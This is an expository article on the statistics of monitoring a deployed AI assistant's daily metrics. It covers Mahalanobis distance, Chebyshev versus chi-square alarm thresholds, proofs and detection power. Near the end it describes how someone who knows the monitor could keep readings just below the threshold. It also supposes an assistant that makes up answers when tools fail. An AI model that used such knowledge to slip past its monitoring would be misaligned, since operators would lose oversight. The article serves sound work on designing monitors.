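# Chebyshev's inequality as a false-alarm guarantee when several metrics of a deployed AI system are monitored together

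## What a monitor of several metrics has to decide

Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity can land far from its mean. It holds for any distribution with a finite mean and standard deviation. The chance that a single quantity lies k or more standard deviations from its mean is at most 1/k², which is a quarter for two standard deviations and a ninth for three. In the multivariate version, the chance that a joint reading of N quantities lies at a distance of t or more from its mean is at most N/t², where the distance accounts for how the quantities vary together. An operator who monitors several metrics of a deployed AI system can use this bound to set an alarm threshold that limits the rate of false alarms.

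Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that answers its customers' questions. Every night the operator calculates five figures from the day's conversations: the harmful-output rate, the refusal rate, the factual-error rate, the tool-failure rate and the complaint rate. The tool-failure rate is the share of the assistant's calls to outside software, such as a search engine or a booking system, that return an error. The five figures make one reading, so N = 5. The monitor checks one reading a day and either raises an alarm, in which case someone spends the next morning going through the logs, or stays silent. The operator tolerates a false alarm on 1% of normal days, or three to four a year.

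### False alarms and missed detections

A false alarm is an alarm on a day when the assistant is behaving normally, and a missed detection is a day when something has gone wrong but no alarm is raised. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) matches these to the type I and type II errors of classical hypothesis testing. It describes false alarms as needlessly interrupting the user and the model's work, and missed detections as giving the operator a false sense of security. The paper's monitors judge a single answer or conversation while the model is still producing it, whereas the monitor in the example judges a whole day, but the errors are of the same kind. In the example, a false alarm takes up a morning of staff time, and after enough of them the staff will probably start ignoring alarms.

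The monitor reduces the day's reading to one number that measures how unusual the day was, and raises an alarm when that number exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and missed detections more common. The false-alarm rate is the probability that one check raises an alarm when the system is behaving normally. The target rate, written α, is the false-alarm rate the operator will accept per check, which is 0.01 in the example.

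Limiting the false-alarm rate does not limit missed detections. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero, but it misses every problem. Schirmer and colleagues tested monitors on a small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, as it solved mathematics problems step by step. With a tolerated false-alarm rate of about 30%, the monitors caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions when they used scores from a separate verifier model, but only about half when they used Mistral's own confidence in its words.

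### The baseline

To call a day unusual, the operator needs a description of usual days. In an invented example with two of the five metrics, the tool-failure rate has a mean, or average, of 3% on normal days, and the complaint rate has a mean of 1%. The variance of a metric is the average squared deviation from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the metric. In this example, the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points for tool failures and 0.1 for complaints. A day with 4% tool failures is therefore two standard deviations above the mean, which gives that day's tool-failure rate a standardised value of 2.

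The covariance of two metrics is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when both tend to be high on the same days, which we would expect here because customers complain when the booking system fails. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. With a correlation of 0.8, the covariance of tool failures and complaints is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.04. For all five metrics, the baseline has five means, five variances and ten covariances. The variances and covariances fill a five-by-five table called the covariance matrix.

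### Why separate limits fall short

The obvious design gives each metric its own limits and raises an alarm when any metric crosses them. If each of five independent metrics has a 1% chance of crossing its limits on a normal day, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The operator, who had agreed to three or four false alarms a year, would get about 18. Lawson's textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* gives the same calculation for industrial quality control, where limits are usually set three standard deviations from the mean. One chart on a normally distributed measurement produces a false signal with probability 0.0027, or once in 370 checks on average, and N independent charts produce at least one with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0027)^N. For five charts, this is one false signal in about 75 checks, so the average run length (the number of checks until the first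 alarm) on a normal process falls to about a fifth of its length with one chart.

The operator can fix this by allowing each metric only a fifth of the target rate, 0.2%. The chance of at least one false alarm is then at most 1%, however the metrics are correlated. But this widens the limits. For a normally distributed metric, they move from 2.58 to 3.09 standard deviations from the mean, so the metric has to deviate further before it triggers an alarm.

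Separate limits also ignore combinations of values, and widening the limits does not fix this. Lawson's chapter has an example with 20 groups of four measurements on two characteristics that normally rise and fall together (the covariances given there imply a correlation of about 0.92). Neither characteristic's separate chart signals, but a joint chart flags groups 10 and 20, in which each value looks ordinary by itself although the pair departs from the usual relation.

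Something similar could happen to the assistant. On a day with 4% tool failures and 0.8% complaints, tool failures are two standard deviations above their mean and complaints are two below. Both are well within their limits, but complaints normally rise with tool failures, and on this day they are low. Perhaps the complaint form is broken, or perhaps the assistant has started to make up an answer whenever a tool fails and the customers have not noticed. The second possibility is the sort of problem the operator most wants to hear about, and it can't be detected from either metric alone.

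### The Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance, D, measures how far a reading lies from the mean after allowing for the spread of each metric and for the correlations among them. If x is the day's reading as a column of N numbers, μ the column of means and Σ the covariance matrix, then

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

With a single metric, D is just the number of standard deviations from the mean. With two metrics whose standardised values are z₁ and z₂ and whose correlation is ρ, the formula becomes

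D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose ρ = 0.8. On a day when tool failures and complaints are both two standard deviations high, the standardised reading is (2, 2). The numerator is 4 − 6.4 + 4 = 1.6 and the denominator is 0.36, so D² ≈ 4.4. On the odd day described above, the reading is (2, −2). The middle term changes sign, so the numerator is 4 + 6.4 + 4 = 14.4 and D² = 40. With no correlation, D² would be 8 on both days.

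The two readings have different values of D² because the two standardised metrics usually move together, so their sum varies a lot (its standard deviation is 1.90) and their difference varies little (0.63). The reading (2, 2) has a sum of 4, about 2.1 standard deviations from the mean, and a difference of zero. The reading (2, −2) has a sum of zero and a difference of 4, which is 6.3 standard deviations from the mean. Squaring 2.1 and 6.3 gives the two values of D², up to rounding.

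All readings with the same D lie on an ellipse around the mean, or on an ellipsoid when there are more than two metrics. *A Generalized T Test and Measure of Multivariate Dispersion* (Hotelling, 1951) explains why an ellipse makes a good boundary between normal and abnormal, using the wartime problem of deciding from where a test bomb lands whether the bomb or its bombsight is defective. Bombs scattered more widely to the left and right of the flight path than along it. An ellipse around the target that follows the shape of the normal scatter and catches 99% of normal bombs has a smaller area than a circle that catches the same share, because it covers the places where normal bombs fall most densely. A defect that scatters bombs widely spreads them almost evenly near the target, so the chance that a defective bomb lands inside a region is roughly proportional to the region's area. The ellipse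 therefore passes fewer defective bombs than the circle at the same rate of false alarms.

Hotelling limited the argument to "a very extensive class of abnormal bombs (though not all kinds)", and noted that someone who knew exactly how a defect scatters bombs might find a better region. Likewise, an operator who feared one particular failure of the assistant could use a test more sensitive to it than D. D also has no sign, so it rises on a day with exceptionally few harmful outputs as well as on a day with exceptionally many, and staff cannot tell from D alone which metric to look at first.

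The distance is named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis. The usual reference is *On the generalized distance in Statistics* (Mahalanobis, 1936), although Hotelling cites a 1930 paper for the idea. By Hotelling's account, Mahalanobis originally used the distance to compare groups of people by their body measurements, and to argue that castes in Bengal had intermarried far more than the accepted rules allowed.

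### Two thresholds for one distance

Once the monitor has reduced the five metrics to D², the operator must choose the value t² above which it raises an alarm. One option is to assume that the metrics are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a normal distribution. If the operator also knows the mean and covariance, D² on normal days follows the chi-square distribution with N degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of N squared independent standard normal variables. The chi-square threshold is the value that this distribution exceeds with probability α, so under these assumptions the false-alarm rate is exactly α. For two metrics, the chance of a D² at least as large as the one observed is e^(−D²/2). The reading (2, 2) is then unremarkable, since about 11% of normal days lie at least as far out, while a reading at least as extreme as (2, −2) should occur about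 twice in a billion days. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) describes a monitor that computes D² over five scores of an AI agent and takes its alarm threshold from the chi-square distribution with five degrees of freedom.

The other choice assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. D² averages exactly N on normal days under any distribution with the given mean and covariance, and that average alone is enough to bound the false-alarm rate by N/t². Setting the bound equal to α gives the Chebyshev threshold, t² = N/α, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α for all such distributions. Statisticians call such a guarantee distribution-free. Hjort (1986), in *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition*, gave the same rule for software that reads symbols on maps, to pick out shapes that belong to none of the known classes. He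 remarked that the resulting bounds are very mild compared with those that assume normality.

Karl Pearson introduced D² in 1900 as a criterion for deciding whether an outlying individual belongs to a given population, and showed that it has the chi-square distribution when that population is normal. Hotelling adapted it for continuous monitoring during the Second World War, while at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group. He developed control charts for multivariate data there and published them in 1947, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Hotelling, Harold*. A control chart plots a statistic at each check against a fixed limit. Hotelling's plotted T², which is D² with a covariance matrix estimated from past records. He first set the limits from the chi-square distribution. When he later found the exact distributions for two of his charts, he saw that those limits were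 appreciably off, even with 256 degrees of freedom from the past records. Chang and Ghafariasl (2025), in *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions*, call Hotelling's chart the most commonly used multivariate chart, but add that it responds poorly to small shifts.

Chebyshev was the second person to prove the one-variable inequality that bears his name. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé had proved it fourteen years before Chebyshev's paper of 1867, and Joseph Liouville printed Bienaymé's paper immediately before Chebyshev's in the journal he edited (Bingham, 2021, *The life, work and legacy of P. L. Chebyshev*). Bienaymé treated the average of independent draws from one distribution, while Chebyshev treated sums of independent discrete variables whose distributions may differ (Seneta, 2013, *A Tricentenary history of the Law of Large Numbers*).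 In 1874 Chebyshev credited the method to Bienaymé.

For the assistant's five metrics and a target rate of 1%, the chi-square threshold for D² is 15.1 and the Chebyshev threshold is 500. An operator can rely on the chi-square threshold only if the metrics are close to normally distributed, and they may not be, because the rate of a rare event such as a harmful output cannot fall below zero and occasionally jumps. The Chebyshev threshold doesn't require normality, but it too assumes a known mean and covariance, which the operator has to estimate from m past readings taken during normal operation. Each day's reading may also be correlated with the previous day's, and each update to the assistant may shift the baseline. It is therefore unclear whether the Chebyshev guarantee holds once the monitor is running.

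A monitor with so high a threshold may detect little. The day with many tool failures and few complaints had D² = 40. If the operator watched only those two metrics, the monitor would raise an alarm with the chi-square threshold of 9.2 but not with the Chebyshev threshold of 200.

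## The proof of the bound and the case in which it is exact

The Chebyshev threshold relies on the fact that D² averages exactly N on normal days, whatever the shape of the distribution. Chen (2007) stated the bound N/t² for the Mahalanobis distance in *A New Generalization of Chebyshev Inequality for Random Vectors* and traced it to Chen's own master's thesis from ten years earlier. The proof below follows Navarro (2013), *A simple proof for the multivariate Chebyshev inequality*.

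### The proof

The proof starts by replacing the N correlated metrics with N uncorrelated ones, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Statisticians call this whitening. We can write any covariance matrix as Σ = TΛTᵀ. The columns of T are N directions at right angles to one another, called the principal components, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance of the readings along each direction. The whitened reading is

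y = Λ^(−1/2) Tᵀ (x − μ),

which gives the day's deviation along each direction in standard deviations. With the two standardised metrics of the earlier example and a correlation of 0.8, the directions are those of the sum and the difference, and the reading (2, −2) becomes (0, 6.3).

On normal days y has mean zero, because x − μ does. Its covariance matrix is Λ^(−1/2) Tᵀ Σ T Λ^(−1/2), which simplifies to the identity matrix. So each component of y has variance 1, and no two components are correlated. Since Σ⁻¹ = TΛ⁻¹Tᵀ, the formula for D² turns into an ordinary squared distance:

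D² = y₁² + y₂² + … + y_N².

Each term averages 1, so D² averages N. Averages add even when the terms depend on one another, so the proof doesn't require independence.

The last step is Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be far above its average. Let p be the probability that D² is t² or more. Those days contribute at least p × t² to the average of D², and all other days contribute at least zero. The average is N, so p × t² ≤ N, and therefore

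P(D ≥ t) ≤ N/t².

For the assistant, N = 5. If D² reached 500 on more than 1% of normal days, those days alone would push its average above 5, which is impossible.

Chen finds the average of D² without whitening, by writing it out term by term. The average is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of Σ⁻¹Σ. This product is the identity matrix, so its trace is N.

Textbooks already had a multivariate version that bounds the plain, unscaled distance from the mean. Chen compared the two versions by the size of the region guaranteed to contain a given share of readings. Plain distance gives a sphere and Mahalanobis distance an ellipsoid, and the sphere's volume is (tr Σ/N)^(N/2) / √(det Σ) times the ellipsoid's. For the assistant's tool failures and complaints, measured in percentage points, a monitor using plain distance with the same guarantee would raise no alarm over an area 4.3 times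 as large as with Mahalanobis distance.

The expression N/t² is older than Chen's thesis. Savage's *Probability Inequalities of the Tchebycheff Type*, a 1952 report for the US National Bureau of Standards, lists a 1947 inequality by Birnbaum, Raymond and Zuckerman that does not use covariances. Its simplest form applies to the sum of the squared standardised values. This sum also has mean N, so its probability of reaching t² is again at most N/t². But the sum is the same for (2, 2) and (2, −2), whereas D² is far larger for the second. Using the covariances therefore changes which readings raise the alarm, but not the false-alarm guarantee.

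### What the operator has to know

The proof needs a finite mean and a finite covariance matrix, and the operator has to know both. The metrics may be skewed, take only a few values, or depend on each other in ways that correlation doesn't capture. If they are jointly normal, the actual false-alarm rate is far below the bound. In Navarro's example with two metrics, D² reaches 8 with a probability of 1.8%, while the bound is 25%.

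The assistant's five metrics all have finite variance because each is a rate between 0% and 100%. An unbounded metric such as response time may not have finite variance if a few very slow responses dominate the average of the squared times.

Knowing the mean and covariance is a stronger requirement. *Explicit Multivariate Bounds of Chebyshev Type* (Csiszár, Fegyverneki and Móri, 2014) gives a formula for working out the effect of an error. If the operator has the right covariance but centres the ellipsoid at a Mahalanobis distance δ from the true mean, the bound becomes (N + δ²)/t². For the assistant, an error of one unit of distance raises it from 1% to 1.2%. If the true covariance matrix is twice the one the operator uses, D² averages 2N and the bound doubles to 2%. If the operator overstates the covariance, the original bound still holds. Savage makes the same point about inequalities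 for a single variable, where an upper limit on the variance can replace the variance. A baseline estimated from past readings needs a modified inequality, such as the one in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance* (2015).

The formula for D² also requires Σ to have an inverse, which it lacks when one metric is an exact linear function of others. Suppose the operator adds a sixth metric, the share of tool calls that succeed. It always equals 100% minus the tool-failure rate, so the readings have zero variance along one direction. Navarro solves this by whitening only the directions with positive variance and replacing N with their number, so the bound remains 5/t². The operator can still use the omitted direction to detect faults in the reporting software. The two rates add up to 100% on every normal day, so an alarm on any day when they don't would add nothing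 to the false-alarm rate.

### A distribution that reaches the bound

No proof can give a lower threshold from the same information, because the bound is exact for some distributions. Markov's step replaces D² with 0 on days when D is below the threshold t and with t² on all other days. These replacements can make the bound loose, but they change nothing if D is 0 on most days and exactly t on the rest.

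Csiszár and colleagues construct a distribution for which the bound is exact. In whitened coordinates, it puts probability 1 − N/t² at the mean and divides the rest equally among the 2N points at distance t along the axes, so each of these points has probability 1/(2t²). The points come in opposite pairs, so the mean is zero. The variance along each axis is 2 × t² × 1/(2t²) = 1, and the covariances are zero because no point has more than one nonzero coordinate. The distribution therefore has the required mean and covariance, and D equals t with probability N/t². The construction requires t² to be at least N, but for smaller t² the bound exceeds 1 and is trivially true.

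A monitor that raises an alarm only when D is strictly above t would not raise one at these points, but moving them slightly outwards and lowering their probability to match brings the false-alarm rate arbitrarily close to N/t². Navarro (2014), in *Can the bounds in the multivariate Chebyshev inequality be attained?*, proved that distributions attain the bounds in the limit, so the bounds are the best possible for regions of this kind. For an operator who knows only the mean and covariance, the Chebyshev threshold is therefore the lowest threshold for D that gives a guarantee for every distribution with that mean and covariance.

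For tool failures and complaints, with a correlation of 0.8 and a target rate of 1%, the threshold is t² = 200, or t = 14.1. Converted back to standardised metrics, the worst case is as follows:

| Tool failures | Complaints | Share of normal days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99% |
| 13.4 | 13.4 | 0.25% |
| −13.4 | −13.4 | 0.25% |
| 4.5 | −4.5 | 0.25% |
| −4.5 | 4.5 | 0.25% |

Under this distribution, both metrics have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, as the baseline requires. All four rare readings have D² = 200.

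These particular metrics could not behave like this, because the tool-failure rate cannot be negative. Its mean is 3% and its standard deviation is 0.5 points, so a value 13.4 standard deviations below the mean would be −3.7%. Vandenberghe, Boyd and Comanor (2007), in *Generalized Chebyshev Bounds via Semidefinite Programming*, concede that the worst-case distribution will often be unrealistic and the bound too conservative. The operator would probably gain little from a bound that applies only to non-negative metrics, because the false-alarm probability for such metrics can still come very close to N/t². Computing the best such bound is also NP-hard in general, as Bertsimas and Popescu (1999) proved in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

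### Rare incidents come close to the worst case

Suppose the monitor watches five independent indicators, each for a different kind of rare incident. Each indicator is 1 on a day when its incident occurs, which has probability 0.001, and 0 otherwise. These incidents are part of normal operation, such as a brief outage at a supplier, so an alarm about one of them is a false alarm.

An indicator with probability p has mean p and variance p(1 − p). When the incident occurs, the indicator's squared standardised value is (1 − p)²/(p(1 − p)) = (1 − p)/p, which is 999 for p = 0.001. When it doesn't, the squared value is p/(1 − p), or about 0.001. So D² is about 0.005 on a day without incidents and just over 999 on a day with one. With the threshold at D² = 999, the bound is 5/999, or 0.5005%. The monitor raises an alarm whenever at least one incident occurs, which has probability 1 − 0.999⁵, or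 0.499%.

The tiny difference between the two figures comes mostly from days with two or more incidents, when D² overshoots the threshold. The distribution is otherwise much like the worst case, with nearly every day almost at the mean and the rare exceptions far out along one axis. The metrics here are fully independent, so assuming independence would hardly improve the bound.

The same is true of the threshold for a 1% target. If each incident has a probability of 1/501, a single incident raises D² to just above 500, and the false-alarm rate is 0.994%. Rescaling a metric does not change D, so the metrics need not take the values 0 and 1. A tool-failure rate of 2.98% on ordinary days and 14.2% on one day in 501 has the same mean and standard deviation as in the running example. An assistant whose booking system goes down about once every 16 months could well show this pattern.

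Each daily rate averages over many conversations, so by the central limit theorem it is nearly normally distributed if the conversations are independent and none of them dominates. Bertsimas and Popescu show that lack of correlation is not enough. For any number of uncorrelated quantities with a common mean and variance, there is a joint distribution under which their average lies t or more standard deviations above its mean with probability 1/(1 + t²). At ten standard deviations this is about 1%, while for a normal distribution it is practically zero. An outage affects all of a day's conversations at once, so they are not independent, and how close the daily rate is to normal depends on how common such shared causes are.

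Savage wrote that equality in inequalities of this type occurs only in exceptional cases, "but you might have that case". The warning seems apt for AI monitoring, since the rates of rare events, such as harmful outputs, are among the metrics operators most want to watch.

### Other alarm regions

The proof bounded the false-alarm rate by the average of D²/t², a function that is never negative and is at least 1 wherever the monitor raises an alarm. The average of any other quadratic function of the metrics with these two properties is also a bound, and it depends only on the mean and covariance. The quadratic with the smallest average gives the best bound for a given alarm region.

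According to Bertsimas and Popescu, Isii and Karlin independently arrived at this approach in 1960. Vandenberghe and colleagues made it practical for regions whose boundaries are quadratic. Their method uses semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices that computers can do efficiently, and constructs a distribution that attains the bound. In one of their examples, three straight lines and two curves enclose a region in the plane. A reading falls inside it with a probability of at least 0.3992, and the worst-case distribution has six possible readings, five of them on the boundary. For an ellipsoid centred at the mean, the best quadratic is D²/t², and the method returns N/t².

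### Separate Chebyshev limits for each metric

The operator could also use the same information to set separate limits for each metric, k standard deviations on either side of its mean. By the one-variable inequality, each metric crosses its limits with probability at most 1/k². The probability that at least one of the N metrics does so is at most the sum of the separate probabilities (the union bound), and so at most N/k². Setting N/k² equal to α gives k² = N/α, the same value as t² in the joint test. With five metrics and a target rate of 1%, the operator would set each metric's limits at 22.4 standard deviations and the limit for D at 22.4.

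The joint test is then the better of the two at detecting problems, because no metric's standardised deviation can exceed D. For two metrics, this follows from writing the formula as

D² = z₁² + (z₂ − ρz₁)² / (1 − ρ²),

where the last term is never negative. In general, D is the largest standardised deviation that any weighted sum of the metrics has on that day, and a single metric is a weighted sum with all its weight in one place. Whenever a metric crosses its separate limit, D has therefore crossed the joint one. The joint test also catches readings that the separate limits miss. With two metrics and a correlation of 0.8, it raises an alarm just beyond (4.5, −4.5), while the separate limits stay silent up to 14.1. The extra alarms make its actual false-alarm rate at least as high as that of the separate limits, but the same 1% guarantee covers both.

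This comparison is a little unfair to the separate limits, because the union bound makes no use of the correlations. When the metrics are uncorrelated, nothing better is possible: in the worst-case distribution only one metric is at its limit at any time, so the separate chances really do add up. When they are correlated, large deviations tend to occur together and the union bound counts some days twice. For two metrics, Berge showed in 1938 that the chance of at least one crossing is at most

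(1 + √(1 − ρ²)) / k².

As Savage notes, a correlation of zero is the least favourable case and a correlation of 1 or −1 is the most favourable. The numerator falls from 2 in the first case to 1 in the second. With ρ = 0.8 it is 1.6, so the limits for a 1% target narrow from 14.1 standard deviations at ρ = 0 to 12.6.

Olkin and Pratt (1958), in *A Multivariate Tchebycheff Inequality*, extended this to any number of metrics. By Csiszár and colleagues' account, they looked for an ellipsoid that fits inside the box formed by the separate limits. Any reading outside the box is also outside the ellipsoid, so a bound on the probability of falling outside the ellipsoid also holds for the box, and the best ellipsoid gives the smallest bound. For two metrics with a correlation of 0.8, the best ellipse has the shape for a correlation of 0.5, and it reproduces Berge's 1.6. The bound is sharp, meaning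 that some distribution attains it, but finding the best ellipsoid requires solving a matrix equation that is hard to solve in general. Olkin and Pratt therefore also gave a looser bound that is easy to compute. Semidefinite programming can now compute the sharp bound numerically, because quadratic inequalities describe the box.

When every pair of metrics has the same correlation ρ, the best ellipsoid leads to a closed formula:

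(√(1 + (N − 1)ρ) + (N − 1)√(1 − ρ))² / (N k²).

If every pair of the assistant's five metrics had a correlation of 0.8, the bound on the false-alarm probability would be 2.95/k² instead of 5/k². The limit on each metric could then drop from 22.4 to 17.2 standard deviations with the same guarantee.

With limits narrowed like this, the joint test no longer catches everything that the separate limits do. Suppose tool failures are 13 standard deviations above their mean one day and complaints are 10.4 above theirs, the value expected from a correlation of 0.8. D is then 13, which is below the joint threshold of 14.1, but tool failures have crossed the narrowed limit of 12.6. The separate limits are better at detecting a large move in one metric when the others follow as usual. The joint test is better when the usual relation between the metrics breaks down, as in a reading like (5, −5), which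 separate limits of 12.6 still miss.

### When the operator knows which direction is harmful

D treats all directions alike, including improvements. Suppose instead that the operator decides beforehand which change would be harmful and describes it by a weighted sum of the metrics. Let s be this sum, standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the monitor raise an alarm when s reaches d. The quadratic

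(s + 1/d)² / (d + 1/d)²

is never negative, and it is at least 1 when s ≥ d. Its average is (1 + 1/d²) / (d + 1/d)², which simplifies to 1/(1 + d²). The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 1/(1 + d²), and the number of metrics no longer matters. For a target rate of 1%, d² is 99 and the threshold is 9.9 standard deviations, whether the sum combines two metrics or fifty.

The same bound, 1/(1 + d²), holds for any convex alarm region, where d is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean to the nearest point of the region. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The proof uses the plane that passes through the nearest point, in whitened coordinates, at right angles to the line from the mean. If the region had a point on the mean's side of this plane, the line from that point to the nearest point would lie in the region and pass closer to the mean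 than the nearest point does, which is impossible. Every reading in the region is therefore on or beyond the plane, and the chance of such a reading is at most 1/(1 + d²).

Bertsimas and Popescu proved this bound by optimisation and built distributions that attain or approach it. They credit an equivalent result, which they call "very little known in the scientific community", to Marshall and Olkin's *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequalities* (1960). For a weighted sum, a single incident indicator can attain the bound. If an incident has a probability of 1%, its indicator is exactly √99 standard deviations above the mean when the incident occurs.

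The table gives the thresholds for a 1% target rate in standard deviations (for the joint test, in units of D).

| Alarm rule | Two metrics | Five metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Joint test on D | 14.1 | 22.4 |
| Separate limits, correlations ignored | 14.1 | 22.4 |
| Separate limits, all correlations 0.8 | 12.6 | 17.2 |
| One weighted sum, upper side only | 9.9 | 9.9 |

Most of the gain comes from fixing the direction, and very little comes from ignoring improvements. The ordinary Chebyshev inequality gives a bound of 1/d² for an alarm on both sides of the weighted sum, which raises the required d² only from 99 to 100. Mudholkar and Rao (1967), in *Some Sharp Multivariate Tchebycheff Inequalities*, report that Marshall and Olkin also found the sharp bound for a convex region taken together with its mirror image.

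One-sided limits on each metric separately bring no such gain. The monitor then raises an alarm if any metric is too high, and the set of readings that raise an alarm is not convex. The union bound gives N/(1 + k²), so for five metrics and a 1% false-alarm bound, k² falls only from 500 to 499. Marshall and Olkin (1960), in *A One-Sided Inequality of the Chebyshev Type*, tightened this bound for correlated metrics, much as Olkin and Pratt had done for two-sided limits.

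The region where all the metrics are high at once is convex. If the five metrics are uncorrelated, the nearest reading with every metric at least k standard deviations above its mean lies at d² = 5k², so a 1% target allows k = 4.4. With all correlations at 0.8, k has to be 9.1, because a joint rise is much less surprising when the metrics usually rise together.

These lower thresholds apply only if the operator fixes the direction before seeing the reading. An operator who picks the most alarming weighted sum after looking at each day's figures is in effect using D, the largest standardised deviation of any weighted sum, so the false-alarm bound is again N/t². An operator worried about two particular kinds of failure could choose two weighted sums in advance and allow each one half of the target false-alarm rate. Each would then need a threshold of 14.1 standard deviations, still well below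 the 22.4 that D requires for five metrics.

An operator can also choose the wrong fixed direction. One who expects tool failures to cause complaints might add the standardised tool-failure and complaint rates. On the day with many tool failures and few complaints, the two deviations cancel and the sum is zero, as it would be if both were ten times as large.

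## How high the Chebyshev threshold is and what it fails to detect

The Chebyshev threshold for D² is N/α, so it doubles when the operator doubles the number of metrics or halves the target rate. The chi-square threshold grows much more slowly in both cases. The chi-square values below come from a standard reference table, *Upper tail probabilities of chi-squared distributions*.

| Metrics (N) | Chi-square, α = 5% | Chebyshev, α = 5% | Chi-square, α = 1% | Chebyshev, α = 1% |
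|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 20 | 6.63 | 100 |
| 2 | 5.99 | 40 | 9.21 | 200 |
| 5 | 11.07 | 100 | 15.09 | 500 |
| 10 | 18.31 | 200 | 23.21 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 31.41 | 400 | 37.57 | 2,000 |

For a 1% target, the assistant's chi-square threshold is a distance of 3.9 and its Chebyshev threshold is a distance of 22.4. If the operator wanted a false alarm on only 0.01% of normal days, the chi-square threshold on squared distance would rise to 25.7 and the Chebyshev threshold to 50,000, which correspond to distances of 5.1 and 224.

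### The false-alarm rates behind the thresholds

If the metrics are jointly normal, the Chebyshev threshold produces practically no false alarms. With five metrics and a large x, the chance that D² exceeds x is approximately

√(2x/π) × (1 + x/3) × e^(−x/2),

which is about 10⁻¹⁰⁵ for x = 500. The operator was willing to accept 10⁻². Even the lowest Chebyshev threshold in the table, for one metric and a 5% target, gives a false-alarm rate of only about eight in a million.

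The chi-square threshold, by contrast, can be too low when the metrics are not normal. At D² = 15.09 the Chebyshev bound is 5/15.09, or 33%, and the extremal distribution from the previous section attains it. In that case the operator, who expected three or four false alarms a year, would get about 121. This worst-case rate is 33 times the 1% target, and the Chebyshev threshold is higher than the chi-square threshold by the same factor. For the same target, the worst-case rate is 15% with one metric and 53% with twenty.

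*Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (Renganathan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2019) makes the same comparison for industrial control systems. The monitor computes D² for the difference between the sensor readings and the predictions of a plant model. The paper plots the worst-case false-alarm rate of both thresholds against the target rate, and the chi-square threshold's rate is much higher than the target.

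### How large a failure has to be

To calculate how often a monitor detects a failure, we need to assume what the failure does to the metrics. The usual assumption is that it moves their mean by some vector δ and leaves them jointly normal with the same covariance. D² then follows the noncentral chi-square distribution, as Dey, Cherkaoui and Hassan (2025), in *Wavelet-Packet-based Noise Signatures With Higher-Order Statistics for Anomaly Prediction*, show for a detector of anomalies in sensor signals. Apart from N, this distribution depends only on

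λ = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ,

the squared Mahalanobis distance between the old mean and the new one. The size of the shift is therefore s = √λ, in the same units as D. A failure that moves the metrics in a direction in which they vary a lot anyway has a small s and is hard to detect.

For five metrics, the chance that one check raises an alarm is very nearly

Φ(s − t) + φ(s − t) × (1/s + t/s² − 1/s³),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, φ is its density and t is the threshold in units of distance. With the chi-square threshold of 3.9, the monitor detects a shift of 2 units on 12% of days, a shift of 4 on 74% and a shift of 5 on 94%. With the Chebyshev threshold of 22.4, a shift of 10 units raises an alarm with a probability of about 10⁻³⁴, and a shift of 20 does so on only 1.2% of days.

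The next table gives the shift that each threshold detects half the time, at a target rate of 1%.

| Metrics (N) | Chi-square threshold | Chebyshev threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 14.1 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 22.3 |
| 10 | 3.8 | 31.5 |
| 20 | 4.3 | 44.5 |

Adding metrics can make the monitor much less sensitive with the Chebyshev threshold than with the chi-square threshold. Suppose the operator adds 15 metrics that are uncorrelated with the first five, and a failure affects only the first five. The added metrics don't change the failure's s, but the s needed for the monitor to detect a failure half the time doubles with the Chebyshev threshold and rises by only 30% with the chi-square threshold.

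Suppose the assistant has 10,000 independent conversations a day and produces a harmful output in one out of 1,000. The normal daily count then has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.2. If the other four metrics are uncorrelated with this one and do not change, the chi-square threshold detects a rise to about 20 harmful outputs a day half the time. The count must rise to about 80 for the Chebyshev threshold to detect it as often. The tool failure rate, with a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, must rise to 4.7% for the chi-square threshold and 14.1% for the Chebyshev threshold.

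Correlation makes a failure easier to detect if the failure breaks the usual relation between the metrics. With all correlations at 0.8, a rise in tool failures alone has to reach only 8.5% for an even chance of a Chebyshev alarm. But if all five metrics rise together, as they normally do, each has to rise by about 20 standard deviations for the same chance.

Some failures make the metrics vary more without changing their averages. If every metric's standard deviation grows by the same factor, the chi-square threshold detects the change on half of all days once the factor reaches 1.9. The Chebyshev threshold doesn't reach that detection rate until the factor is 10.7.

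These calculations are for failures that happen by chance. Renganathan and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the plant's model, can read and alter every sensor, and keeps D² just below the threshold so that no alarm sounds. They computed an ellipsoid that contains every state the attacker could steer the plant into. The sum of the squares of its semi-axes was inversely proportional to the target rate, so halving the target rate lets the attacker push the plant about 1.4 times as far. Renganathan and colleagues therefore warn against judging the Chebyshev threshold by its low false-alarm rate alone.

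The same reasoning applies to anyone who misuses the assistant and knows how the operator monitors it. With five metrics, the region where the monitor raises no alarm has about 6,300 times as much volume under the Chebyshev threshold as under the chi-square threshold.

### Monitors that can never raise an alarm

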